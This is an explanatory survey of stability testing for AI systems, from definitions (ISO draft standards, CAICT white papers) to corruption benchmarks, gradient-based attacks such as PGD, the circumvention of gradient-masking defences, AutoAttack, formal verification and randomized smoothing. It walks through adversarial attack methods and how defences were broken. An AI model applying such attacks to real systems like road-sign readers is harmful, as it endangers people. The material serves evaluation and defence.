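# Stability testing of AI systems from the digital to the physical domain: methods and their limits

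## What stability is, and the digital and physical domains

Stability testing checks whether an AI system gives the same output after its input changes in a way that should make no difference. For example, a tester might take a photograph that a program labels correctly, add a little noise, run the program again and compare the two labels. The noise is a perturbation, which is a specified change to the input or to the conditions in which the system works. Other perturbations include rotating the photograph by up to ten degrees and putting fog of a stated density in front of the camera. Researchers first ran such tests on computer files and have since extended them to printed objects, bad weather, failing sensors, and robots and cars that act on what their sensors pick up.

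Most programs that recognise images or speech are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on very many numerical weights that training fits to examples. Nobody can tell from the weights which changes to the input will alter the output, so engineers have to test changes or, for small networks and simple changes, prove mathematically that no change of a given kind alters the output.

### From a road sign to the brakes

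When a car that reads traffic signs approaches a stop sign, its camera lens focuses some of the sunlight or headlamp light reflected by the sign onto a sensor, which turns it into numbers. Image-processing software fills in the colours, suppresses noise and adjusts the brightness. A neural network then labels the resulting image "stop", usually with a score for how strongly the image fits that label. The planner, the software that works out how the car should move, combines the label with the car's speed, its map and earlier labels, and sends a command to the brakes.

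A tester can interfere with this chain at nearly every link. Tests in the digital domain alter the data after capture, such as the pixels of a stored image. Tests in the physical domain alter the world, the sensor or the machine, so the change must pass through real capture before reaching the model.

| Link in the chain | What a physical test can change there | What a digital test can change there |
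|---|---|---|
| Scene | Stickers, dirt or snow on the sign; its angle and distance | – |
| Light | Low sun, darkness, glare | – |
| Lens | Raindrops, scratches, poor focus | – |
| Sensor | Heat, vibration, a faulty row of pixels | – |
| Image processing | – | The raw sensor data on their way in |
| Model | – | The finished image on its way in |
| Planner | – | The labels and scores on their way in |
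| Brakes | Worn pads, a wet road | – |

A digital test can imitate the upper rows, for example by painting a sticker or a snowflake into a stored image. But the painted sticker reaches the model exactly as the tester drew it, whereas the camera alters the appearance of a real one. Suppose the camera has a focal length equivalent to 2,000 pixels. A sign 75 centimetres wide then spans 30 pixels at a distance of 50 metres and 150 pixels at 10 metres, while a sticker 5 centimetres wide spans two pixels and then ten. At the longer distance, blur and noise suppression may remove the sticker from the image. Real capture can also add effects that the tester didn't think to draw, such as the streak of light that a wet lens spreads around a headlamp. Digital tests are cheaper and more repeatable. A tester can run the same ten thousand altered files every night, whereas two photographs of the same sign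 almost never match in every pixel.

A stored image is also only one of many that the car would capture. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car takes 2.9 seconds to go from 50 metres away to 10 metres away, and a camera taking 30 images a second captures about 86 in that time. One wrong label among 86 may have no effect if the planner waits for several labels to agree, but a run of wrong labels when braking has to begin may keep the car from braking in time. So the network can be unstable while the car as a whole brakes as it should, and a test result means little until the tester says whether it concerns the label, the score or the braking command.

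The idea that stability work is moving from the digital to the physical domain comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. Its *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), translated into English by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), named stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues in trustworthy AI. CAICT's broader survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (*人工智能白皮书*, 2022), added in its Chinese text that the focus of stability technology was gradually extending to the physical domain. Its examples are attacks that use printed spectacles to disrupt face recognition, or patterns on a road sign to make a driving system read "stop" as a speed limit.

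The 2022 paper covers testing much more briefly. CAICT called stability testing "key" and named Huawei and Baidu among the companies with tools for it. The Chinese text describes these tools as based on "fuzzy theory", which probably means fuzzing, or running a program on masses of automatically altered inputs. The passage is therefore evidence that CAICT saw stability technology as a whole heading into the physical world, but it doesn't show whether testing in particular had done so by 2022. CAICT also used "stability" more broadly than engineers usually do. It included poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples used for training, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, even though a poisoned model may give perfectly steady output when its input changes a little.

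### The definition and its formula

The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing neural networks, defines stability more narrowly, as the ability of an AI system to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input" (ISO, 2025). The draft dates from December 2025. By June 2026 voting on it had closed, but ISO still listed it as under development. Its companion on mathematical proof, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023), uses concepts that partly match those in the draft.

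As a formula, write x for an input, f(x) for the system's output on it, and N(x) for the neighbourhood of x, meaning the set of all altered versions that the tester has decided to include. The system is stable at x if

f(x') = f(x) for every x' in N(x).

For an image x, the neighbourhood N(x) might contain every version in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than some small amount. It might instead contain all rotations up to ten degrees, or all mirror images. ISO gives noise of increasing strength and rotations as examples. A model is stable only against particular changes, so calling it stable is meaningless until someone specifies the neighbourhood.

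A stability claim covers every input in a neighbourhood, and there can be too many to test individually. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. If each may stay the same, rise by one level or fall by one level, the neighbourhood contains 3 to the power of 12,288 images, a number with 5,863 digits. Formal methods try to prove the claim for the whole set at once. Statistical methods sample from the set, and ISO acknowledges that they offer no guarantee, though they can explore more widely and can find a counterexample.

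In the physical domain, the formula ranges over scenes that the tester alters. Let s be a scene and c(s) the image that the camera captures of it. The tester asks whether f(c(s')) = f(c(s)) for every altered scene s' in some set, such as all the ways in which a 5-centimetre sticker can sit on a stop sign at distances between 10 and 50 metres. The same scene yields a slightly different image each time, because the number of photons that land on each pixel fluctuates and the car shakes. The tester can therefore only count how often the output stayed the same, and needs repeated runs on the unaltered sign for comparison.

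### Robustness, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

People often use "stable" and "robust" as synonyms. In the draft standard, robustness is the wider term. A robust system performs as well as before under any conditions, and this general goal includes several more specific properties. Nobody can test a system under all conditions, and Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, use a narrower definition, by which a model is robust if input variations from a specified domain of changes do not push its predictive performance below a permitted tolerance. The tolerance depends on what the model is used for. They would permit less degradation in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters spam.

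Robustness in this sense refers to performance, so measuring it generally requires knowing the right answers. Stability compares one output with another, and ISO points out that tests based on such comparisons can run on unlabelled data. A carmaker with a million unlabelled road images can measure how often noise changes the predicted labels, but not how often those labels are right.

Sensitivity, in ISO's sense, is looser than stability, which requires an identical output. It concerns whether the output stays within a certain range, or how far the model's confidence moves, when the input varies. For example, if the sign reader also estimates the distance to the sign, adding noise might be allowed to change the estimate by up to half a metre. In symbols, the requirement is |f(x') − f(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is the largest permitted change. A check can also limit change in only one direction. One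 of ISO's examples appends a positive phrase to a text and checks that the score for positive sentiment does not fall by more than a set amount. The term is awkward because in ordinary speech, and in most research papers, a "sensitive" model is one that reacts too much.

To assess relevance, the analyst uses interpretability techniques to estimate how much each part of the input influenced the output, and then judges whether that influence is acceptable. A sign-reading system that outputs "stop" because of the red octagon would pass, but one that does so because of the hedge behind the sign would fail, even if its output stayed the same under noise. ISO acknowledges that the analysis applies to only one input at a time, that explanations can vary widely between inputs, and that the verdict depends on a person's subjective judgment.

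Reachability is whether a system controlled by the network can end up in a given set of states, for example past the stop line and still moving. The inputs form a sequence, because each braking command changes what the camera captures next, whereas a stability test treats each image separately.

Some other uses of "stability" have little to do with the ISO definition. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a software library that uses the word to mean the steadiness of both predictions and predicted probabilities under natural perturbation, which combines what ISO calls stability and sensitivity. The entry also mentions consistency after retraining. Ben Braiek and Khomh likewise call reproducibility "a strong stability property", meaning that two training runs on different samples from the same source should lead to the same conclusions. Reproducibility in this sense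 is a property of the procedure that produces models, and a reproducible procedure could still produce sign readers that all fail in light rain.

Giving the same answer to a repeated question is a separate property, because the input does not change at all. Many chatbots pick their words partly at random, so f(x) can differ between two runs on the same x. If such a system changes its answer on 10% of exact repeats and on 12% of repeats with a typing error, the typing errors account for very little of the change, but a tester who never ran the exact repeats would report 12% instability. A sign reader without built-in randomness usually avoids this problem. However, moving a network to different hardware can change its arithmetic, so ISO wants the thresholds checked again after deployment.

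Control engineers were using a concept of stability long before anyone tested neural networks for it, and their concept concerns motion over time. A resting state, such as a car driving in the centre of its lane, is Lyapunov stable if a car that starts close enough to the centre stays close to it. Formally, for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that starting within δ of the resting state keeps the system within ε of it at all later times. If the car also eventually returns to the centre, the state is asymptotically stable. This kind of stability can conflict with the ISO formula. When a gust pushes the car to the left, the controller has to change its output and steer right. A controller whose output stayed the same under gusts would satisfy the ISO formula, but the car would leave the road.

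### Inside and outside the intended domain

Whether a perturbation is fair depends on what the system is for. ISO uses "domain" to mean the inputs a system is meant to process, and distinguishes robustness inside that domain from robustness outside it. For cars and robots, engineers describe the boundary with an operational design domain, which states the places, weather, speeds and hours in which the system is meant to work.

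In-domain robustness covers difficult or rare conditions within the boundary. ISO's example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background voices, a cheap microphone and a rare technical word borrowed from English are all within its domain, but Austrian German is outside it. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers shows users how it would perform in Austria, but doesn't extend its domain. For a sign reader, a faded sign in drizzle would normally be inside the domain, and a foreign sign with a different layout would be outside. Ben Braiek and Khomh mention signs under heavy snow, for a model trained on images from a region where snow is rare. Whether that snow is in-domain depends on what the maker has promised.

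The boundary is less clear than these cases suggest. ISO places adversarial robustness inside the domain. This concerns inputs deliberately altered to make a model err, such as signs with stickers added, which few makers would list among the conditions they designed for. ISO also counts a case as out-of-domain when every input is familiar and only the mixture has changed. Its example is a recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women that is used on a population that is 80% male.

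The same thing can happen to a sign reader. Suppose it labels 97% of signs correctly by day and 87% by night. If its makers test it on equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 92%. For a driver who does 80% of her driving in the dark, its accuracy is 0.2 × 97 + 0.8 × 87, or 89%. This three-point drop comes from distribution shift, the difference between the data used in training or testing and the data met in use. A stability test would not detect it, because nobody has perturbed an image and no output has changed.

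### Accuracy and stability on a thousand images

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. To see how it differs from stability, suppose a tester runs the sign reader on 1,000 images, adds noise to each, and runs the reader again.

| Before noise | After noise | Images | Output unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 845 | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | 95 | No |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | No |
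| Wrong | The same wrong label | 25 | Yes |
| Wrong | Another wrong label | 30 | No |

Before the noise is added, 845 + 95 = 940 labels are correct, an accuracy of 94%. Afterwards, 845 + 5 = 850 are correct, or 85%. The output stays the same on 845 + 25 = 870 images, so stability is 87%. One of the scores that Ben Braiek and Khomh describe divides accuracy after the perturbation by accuracy before it. Here that score is 85/94, or about 0.90.

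Accuracy falls by 9 points because 95 images lose the correct label and 5 gain it, but the label changes on 130 images. The other 30 go from one wrong label to another, which does not affect accuracy. These changes may still matter for the car, since mistaking a limit of 50 for 60 is a smaller error than mistaking it for 120. The 25 images that get the same wrong label both times count as successes in a stability test. For example, a sign reader that takes a certain yield sign for a priority sign, with and without noise, is stable on that sign.

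Stability can't be calculated from the two accuracies either, so measuring it requires comparing the outputs image by image. If accuracy on the 1,000 images is 94% before noise and 85% after, stability could be as high as 91%, if all 60 original errors stayed the same. It could be as low as 79%, if noise corrected all 60 and made 150 correct labels wrong. Even if accuracy is 94% both times, the labels could have changed on 120 images, with 60 corrected and 60 made wrong.

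At most 87% of the images in this set are truly stable. By definition, an image is stable only if the model gives the same output for every copy in the neighbourhood, and the tester tried just one noisy copy of each. The 130 images whose label changed have certainly failed, but some of the other 870 may fail on the next draw of noise.

### When the output ought to change

A program that outputs "stop" for every image satisfies the formula, because no change to the image alters its answer. If a test set contains 50 kinds of sign in equal numbers, the program's accuracy is 2%. Its ratio of accuracies is still 2% divided by 2%, or 1, which is the score of a fully robust model. Ben Braiek and Khomh address this problem by treating good performance on ordinary data as a necessary condition for robustness. For the same reason, a stability figure should be reported with an accuracy figure.

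Requiring stability at every possible input would also be a mistake. Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so any picture of a stop sign can be turned into any picture of a speed limit sign of the same size in at most 255 steps, each changing no value by more than one level. If the model were stable against one-level changes at every image along the way, it would have to give both pictures the same label. A model that can tell the signs apart must therefore change its label somewhere in between. Testers can reasonably require stability around real images of signs, with the label changes falling among in-between pictures that cameras are unlikely to produce.

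Even around real images, the size of a change in pixels is a poor guide to its importance. In a 30 by 30 pixel greyscale image of a 30 speed limit sign, with brightness from 0 to 1, dimming every pixel by 0.2 does not change the limit shown. Turning 20 white pixels black may be enough to close the gaps in the 3 and make the sign read 80. By the usual straight-line measure of distance, the dimmed image is 0.2 × √900 = 6 units from the original, while the image with the new number is only √20, or about 4.5, units away. A neighbourhood wide enough to include the dimmed image therefore also includes the one that reads 80, and a system that was stable over the whole neighbourhood would have to read both as 30.

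Trained networks make errors of this kind. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks are too sensitive to changes that do not matter for the task and too invariant to many that do. They worked with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found that one can alter the task-relevant content of almost any image in either collection, such as what makes it a 3 or a dog, without changing the network's internal activations. They partly blamed the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for assigning high probability to the right label. If a network can do this from a few cues, the objective does little to make it register the others.

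Training a network for stability can make it more likely to ignore changes in meaning. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found this on MNIST in networks that others had hardened against pixel changes of limited size, some by training on adversarial examples and some with a mathematical certificate. They turned images of one digit into another without changing the network's decision, and could reduce the true accuracy of hardened networks to that of random guessing, about one in ten. A stability test that included those altered digits would have counted each unchanged decision as a pass.

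The remedy is to include in the neighbourhood only changes that leave the right answer the same. This is easy to decide for a slight dimming, but physical changes require human judgment, and some cases are close. A dusting of snow on a round speed-limit sign should not alter the reading. A thick layer hides the number, so a system that still outputs "30" may be guessing, and it would be better to report that the sign is unreadable. Under ISO's treatment of robustness, detecting a perturbation and handing control to a human operator can count as the robust response. Under the formula, the same handover is a failure of stability unless the tester has excluded thick snow from the neighbourhood.

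## Stability tests on digital inputs

Even a well-chosen neighbourhood usually contains too many altered images to try them all. A tester can run a fixed list of changes, search for the most damaging change, try to prove that no damaging change exists, or draw changes at random and count the failures. These methods support different claims, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Fixed corruptions

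*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduces ImageNet-C, a fixed test set made by applying 15 kinds of damage to the validation photographs of ImageNet. Three kinds add noise, four blur the picture, four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, and four are digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each is applied at five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of every photograph. The tester runs a trained model on all of them and counts the errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the same corruptions, because a network tuned on one kind of blur can still fail on another, which would make its score misleading.

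Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. The score therefore compares the model with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. For a corruption c, write E(s,c) for the model's error rate at severity s and A(s,c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)].

Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 30, 35, 40, 50 and 65%, which add up to 220, and AlexNet's add up to 400. The model's corruption error for fog is then 220/400, or 55%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruption types.

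ResNet-50, a standard network a few years younger than AlexNet, has an mCE of 76.7%, meaning that it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean photographs its error rate is 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, or 55% as many errors, so corruption removes much of its advantage. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105%, meaning that corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. They concluded that robustness to corruption in itself had barely changed between the two networks. Some larger designs did better, with ResNeXt-101 reaching a relative score of 80.1%.

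A low mCE means that a model performs well on average over these 75 effects. The average gives every kind of corruption equal weight, even those that are rare where the model will be used, and it can hide poor performance on particular ones. For example, ResNet-50's corruption error is 57% for brightness but 89% for frosted-glass blur.

### Searching for the worst case

Noise is a mild test because its effects mostly cancel out. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each has the same small influence on the score for "stop", and noise moves each up or down by eight levels at random, the net effect is typically that of about √3,072, or 55, numbers all shifting the score in the same direction. Someone who chooses the direction for each number can make all 3,072 shift the score the same way, which has about 55 times the effect. Real networks are more complicated, but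 this difference explains why a model whose labels don't change under heavy noise can fail after a change that people can hardly see.

To find those directions, a tester uses the loss, a number that rises as the network assigns less probability to the right label. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step

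x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ],

where y is the right label, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image, α is the step size, and Π moves any value that has left the neighbourhood back to its edge. Suppose a pixel value of 120 may change by at most eight levels, the search starts at a random point where the value is 121, and α is two levels. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, so Π sets it to 128.

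Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at different altered images but at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They also used PGD for training, repeatedly attacking the training images and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Their best network trained this way was 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, under the strongest attacks they tried.

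A search that finds an altered image with a different label proves that the model is unstable at that image, but a search that finds nothing may have been a poor one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient that guides the search, and altered images that changed the label still existed.

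Some of these defences put a step in front of the network that had no useful gradient, such as one that cleaned up the image in discrete jumps. Others changed the image at random before each run, so a gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. Others passed the image through a chain of calculations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded.

Athalye and colleagues got round each obstacle. For a cleaning step, they ran the defended network normally but calculated the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. Cleaning changes the image only a little, so this gradient is slightly wrong but still points in a useful direction. For random changes, they averaged the gradient over many draws, a technique that also helps attackers build perturbations that still work after printing and viewing. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, reducing four to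 0% accuracy. Adversarial training by Mądry's method, which does not spoil gradients, kept an accuracy of 47%.

The same paper lists signs that a test is faulty:

- A single large step finds more failures than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient search missed.
- Some images resist even when the attacker may change them without limit, although the attacker could then simply replace the picture.

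Ordinary PGD can stall even without a deliberate defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced one cause to the size of a network's scores. The label depends only on which score is highest, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes no label. But it pushes the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 model, dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work far better and lowered the model's apparent robustness.

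Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning for each new model. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with steps twice as large as the permitted change, check at intervals whether the loss is still rising, and if it is not, halve the step and return to the best image so far. One uses the ordinary loss. The other uses

−(z(y) − z(other)) / (z(1) − z(3)),

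where z(y) is the score of the right label, z(other) is the highest score among the wrong ones, and z(1) and z(3) are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio the same. The remaining two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which uses no gradient and tries up to 5,000 altered images. A model gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail.

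Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. With a version that needs slightly more computation, accuracy was below the published figure for all but one model. With the standard suite, it was more than ten percentage points below the published figure for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a model that passes may still fail against an attack designed specifically for that model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the suite, therefore also accepts results from such tailored attacks, with the aim of showing the best available estimate of each model's accuracy.

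Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026. The best results were as follows.

| Images | Permitted change | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per value | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Straight-line distance of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 levels per value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels per value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

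All four models come from *MeanSparse* (2024), in which Amini and colleagues modify a network after training. The newest entries on the leaderboard date from the same year. The CIFAR-10 model in the first row scores 78.21% under 50 steps of PGD, about three points higher than under AutoAttack, so the choice of attack still affects scores at the top of the leaderboard.

The defences also reduce accuracy on unaltered images, which a buyer who reads only the robust accuracy would miss. The best ordinary ImageNet model in Bunzel's survey classifies 91.0% of these images correctly, 12 percentage points more than the most robust model. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared each of the 30 robust ImageNet models with an ordinary network of the same or a closely related design, the average gap was 8.5 points.

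Larger networks and more data will probably not bring these scores to 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks this model first on CIFAR-10, although the MeanSparse entry in Bunzel's survey scores higher. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from a series of smaller training runs that accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small trial, people also labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted, but a model would still have to give that label to get a perfect score.

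### Proving that no change alters the label

A proof covers every image in the neighbourhood, including those that no attack has found. Here is how formal verification works on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.8).

The final score is s = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3, and the label is "stop" if s is above zero. The original input, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, gives s = 0.3. Each of these two values may change by up to 0.1.

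The quick method computes the possible range of each number in the network. With x₁ between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 0.4. The score therefore lies between 0 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 and 0.4 − 0 + 0.3 = 0.7. Since this range includes negative scores, the method cannot prove that the label is stable.

But the range is too wide because it combines the lowest value of h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.5, with the highest value of h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.7, and x₁ cannot be both. An exact method accounts for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same inputs. Neither x₁ − x₂ nor x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 can fall below zero in this neighbourhood, so the "max" has no effect and the score simplifies to 1.1 − 2x₂. The score is lowest at the largest permitted x₂, 0.5, where it is 0.1. This proves that the label is "stop" throughout the neighbourhood.

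The exact method needs much more computation when a hidden unit can be either zero or positive within the neighbourhood, because the verifier may have to treat the two cases separately. Thirty such units can create 2³⁰ cases, about a billion, and large image networks have far more than thirty units. Practical tools combine quickly computed ranges with selective splitting, and may end without an answer. Awadid and Robert describe the test procedures of the French research programme Confiance.ai in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*. They note that formal methods may be infeasible for complex models or for models without a formal specification, and they name data dimension and tool compatibility as constraints.

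Randomized smoothing scales to larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier around the old one. Given an image, the new classifier makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the old network on each copy, and outputs the commonest label. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The new classifier's output then stays the same for every image within a straight-line distance of

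R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 because 95% of the distribution lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

The formula follows from the overlap between the noisy copies of the original image and those of the changed image. Changing the image by a distance d shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by d. If d is small compared with σ, the two distributions largely overlap, so a label common in one must also be common in the other. In the worst case, the winning label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and its rival's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). These probabilities are equal when d reaches R, so the rival can win only beyond that distance.

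With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.645), or about 0.82. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so turning a single greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of 1, which falls outside the guarantee. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 0.82 allows each number to change by just under four levels, less than half the limit in the usual CIFAR-10 attack test.

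The tester has to estimate pA by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 0.933. With σ = 0.5 and pB taken as the remaining 0.067, the radius is 0.75. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the bound on pA rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 1.9. More noise also increases the radius, but σ = 0.5 is half of the full brightness range, and the original network must still recognise the object through the noise. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is slow because it needs many runs per image, and it does not show that the label is correct. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences, including smoothing, could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large.

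### Comparing outputs without labels

A metamorphic test checks a relation that should hold between the outputs for two related inputs. In the simplest case, the outputs should be identical, and the test is a stability test. In other cases, the output should change in a particular way. For example, when a tester mirrors an image of a "keep left" sign, the output should switch to "keep right".

A broken relation reveals errors even when the tester does not know the right answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 road signs, noise changed 130 labels. If noise should never change the right answer, at least one label in each of those 130 pairs must be wrong. The tester can therefore report at least 130 errors among the 2,000 outputs without labelling any images. The true number was 210, because the test cannot detect a pair in which both labels are wrong in the same way.

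Hendrycks and Dietterich applied this idea in ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C made of short sequences. In one sequence, a photograph slides across the frame one pixel at a time, and in others it slowly rotates, brightens or changes size. The score is based on the share of neighbouring frame pairs that get different labels. When images changed size gradually, the network ResNet-18 switched labels between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. The results also confirm that greater accuracy does not guarantee greater stability, since adding batch normalisation, a common training aid, to the network VGG-19 improved its accuracy on corrupted images but made its labels less steady on these sequences.

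For text, ISO points to CheckList, which generates tests by automatically altering large numbers of sentences. One test swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, so that "The hotel was lovely" becomes "The hotle was lovely", and checks that the output stays the same. Another adds a random web address to the end of a social media post. CheckList gives a failure rate for each kind of change, which is more useful to a developer than a single overall score. The tester still has to check that the changes are harmless. Swapping two letters turns "casual" into "causal", for example, and a model may be right to change its output in response.

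The draft standard requires testers to set the acceptable failure rate before the test and to try perturbations both separately and in meaningful combinations. Awadid and Robert describe a similar procedure for industry. An engineer chooses a perturbation and the largest tolerable effect on the model's behaviour, runs the test, and compares the result with the limit. If the model narrowly fails, the engineer can weaken the perturbation until it passes. This is a sensible way to find the model's working range, as long as the final report states the weaker perturbation as well as the pass. One of the programme's tools, AIMOS, links digital changes to physical causes, using blur for camera vibration and missing columns of pixels for sensor failure. The programme tried its methods on weld inspection and demand forecasting, but the results are confidential.

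### Estimating the probability of a failure

A tester can estimate how often a random change alters the label, instead of asking whether any change does. The tester chooses a probability distribution over the neighbourhood, such as noise of a given strength, then draws altered copies and counts the failures. If none of 10,000 copies fails, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3 in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million copies without a failure. Similar arithmetic limits what test drives can show about failure rates on the road.

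For rarer failures, ISO describes methods borrowed from reliability engineering, including multi-level splitting. The tester might draw 1,000 noisy copies of an input and measure how close each is to changing the label, using the gap between the two highest scores. The next round starts from the 100 copies with the smallest gap. Small random changes to these produce 1,000 new copies, all at least as close to failure as the one farthest from failure among the 100. Each round reaches copies ten times rarer than the last. If the copies begin to fail after six rounds, the failure probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the estimate takes thousands of runs instead of millions.

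An estimated failure probability depends on the chosen distribution of perturbations. A probability of one in a million under random noise is reassuring if the only threat is a noisy sensor. But an attacker does not choose perturbations at random and may find one of the rare failures within a few steps of PGD.

### Language and multimodal models

These methods also apply to language models, but the neighbourhood is different because a word can't be raised by one level. It consists of altered versions of the text, with changes such as typing errors, synonyms, reordered multiple-choice options or an irrelevant sentence at the end. If each word in a 20-word question has five acceptable forms, there are 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion, so the tester again has to use a fixed list, a sample or a search. A search can use the gradient to help choose which word to replace, but it must then try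 real words, because most points between two words don't correspond to any text.

Comparing the outputs is also harder, because two replies can use different words and give the same answer. For a mathematics question, the tester can compare the final numbers, but for a summary or a piece of advice, a person or another model has to decide whether the replies agree, and that judge also makes errors.

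A multimodal model takes both pictures and text, so its input has both kinds of neighbourhood. PGD works on the image input much as it does on a sign reader, with a loss that measures how unlikely the model is to produce a reply chosen by the attacker. The tester can also keep the picture fixed and reword the question, or change both. Adversarial training is much harder to extend to these models. Bartoldson and colleagues needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best model for sorting tiny pictures into ten classes. They argue that the lack of a strong defence even for this task suggests that hardening large general-purpose models may be impractical or impossible.

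### Synthetic changes and natural ones

A limit on pixel changes simplifies the mathematics, but it excludes most of the changes that occur in real camera images. Dimming an image by a fifth lowers a white pixel by 51 levels. Shifting it sideways by one pixel can turn black to white along the edge of a sign. Rain, or a new camera with different colour processing, can change large parts of an image by more than eight levels. All of these images lie outside the usual neighbourhood, so neither a failed attack nor a proof covers them. The fixed corruptions include larger changes, but software produces them, so real weather needs separate tests.

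In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) investigated whether robustness to synthetic changes carries over to unmodified photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, collecting about a billion predictions. The models included 78 ordinary ones and 86 intended to be robust, for example through adversarial training. The conditions included corruptions, PGD attacks and seven natural test sets. One of these sets, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Others show everyday objects in varied scenes or consist of neighbouring video frames.

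A model that is better on the original photographs is usually better on the new ones too, so comparing raw accuracies would confuse robustness with general skill. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the ordinary models that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the old. They defined effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy predicted by the curve.

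If ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the old photographs typically get 69% on the new ones, a model that gets 80% and 72% has an effective robustness of three percentage points. The study also recorded relative robustness, which is how much hardening a model changes its accuracy on the new photographs. A useful defence should improve both effective and relative robustness.

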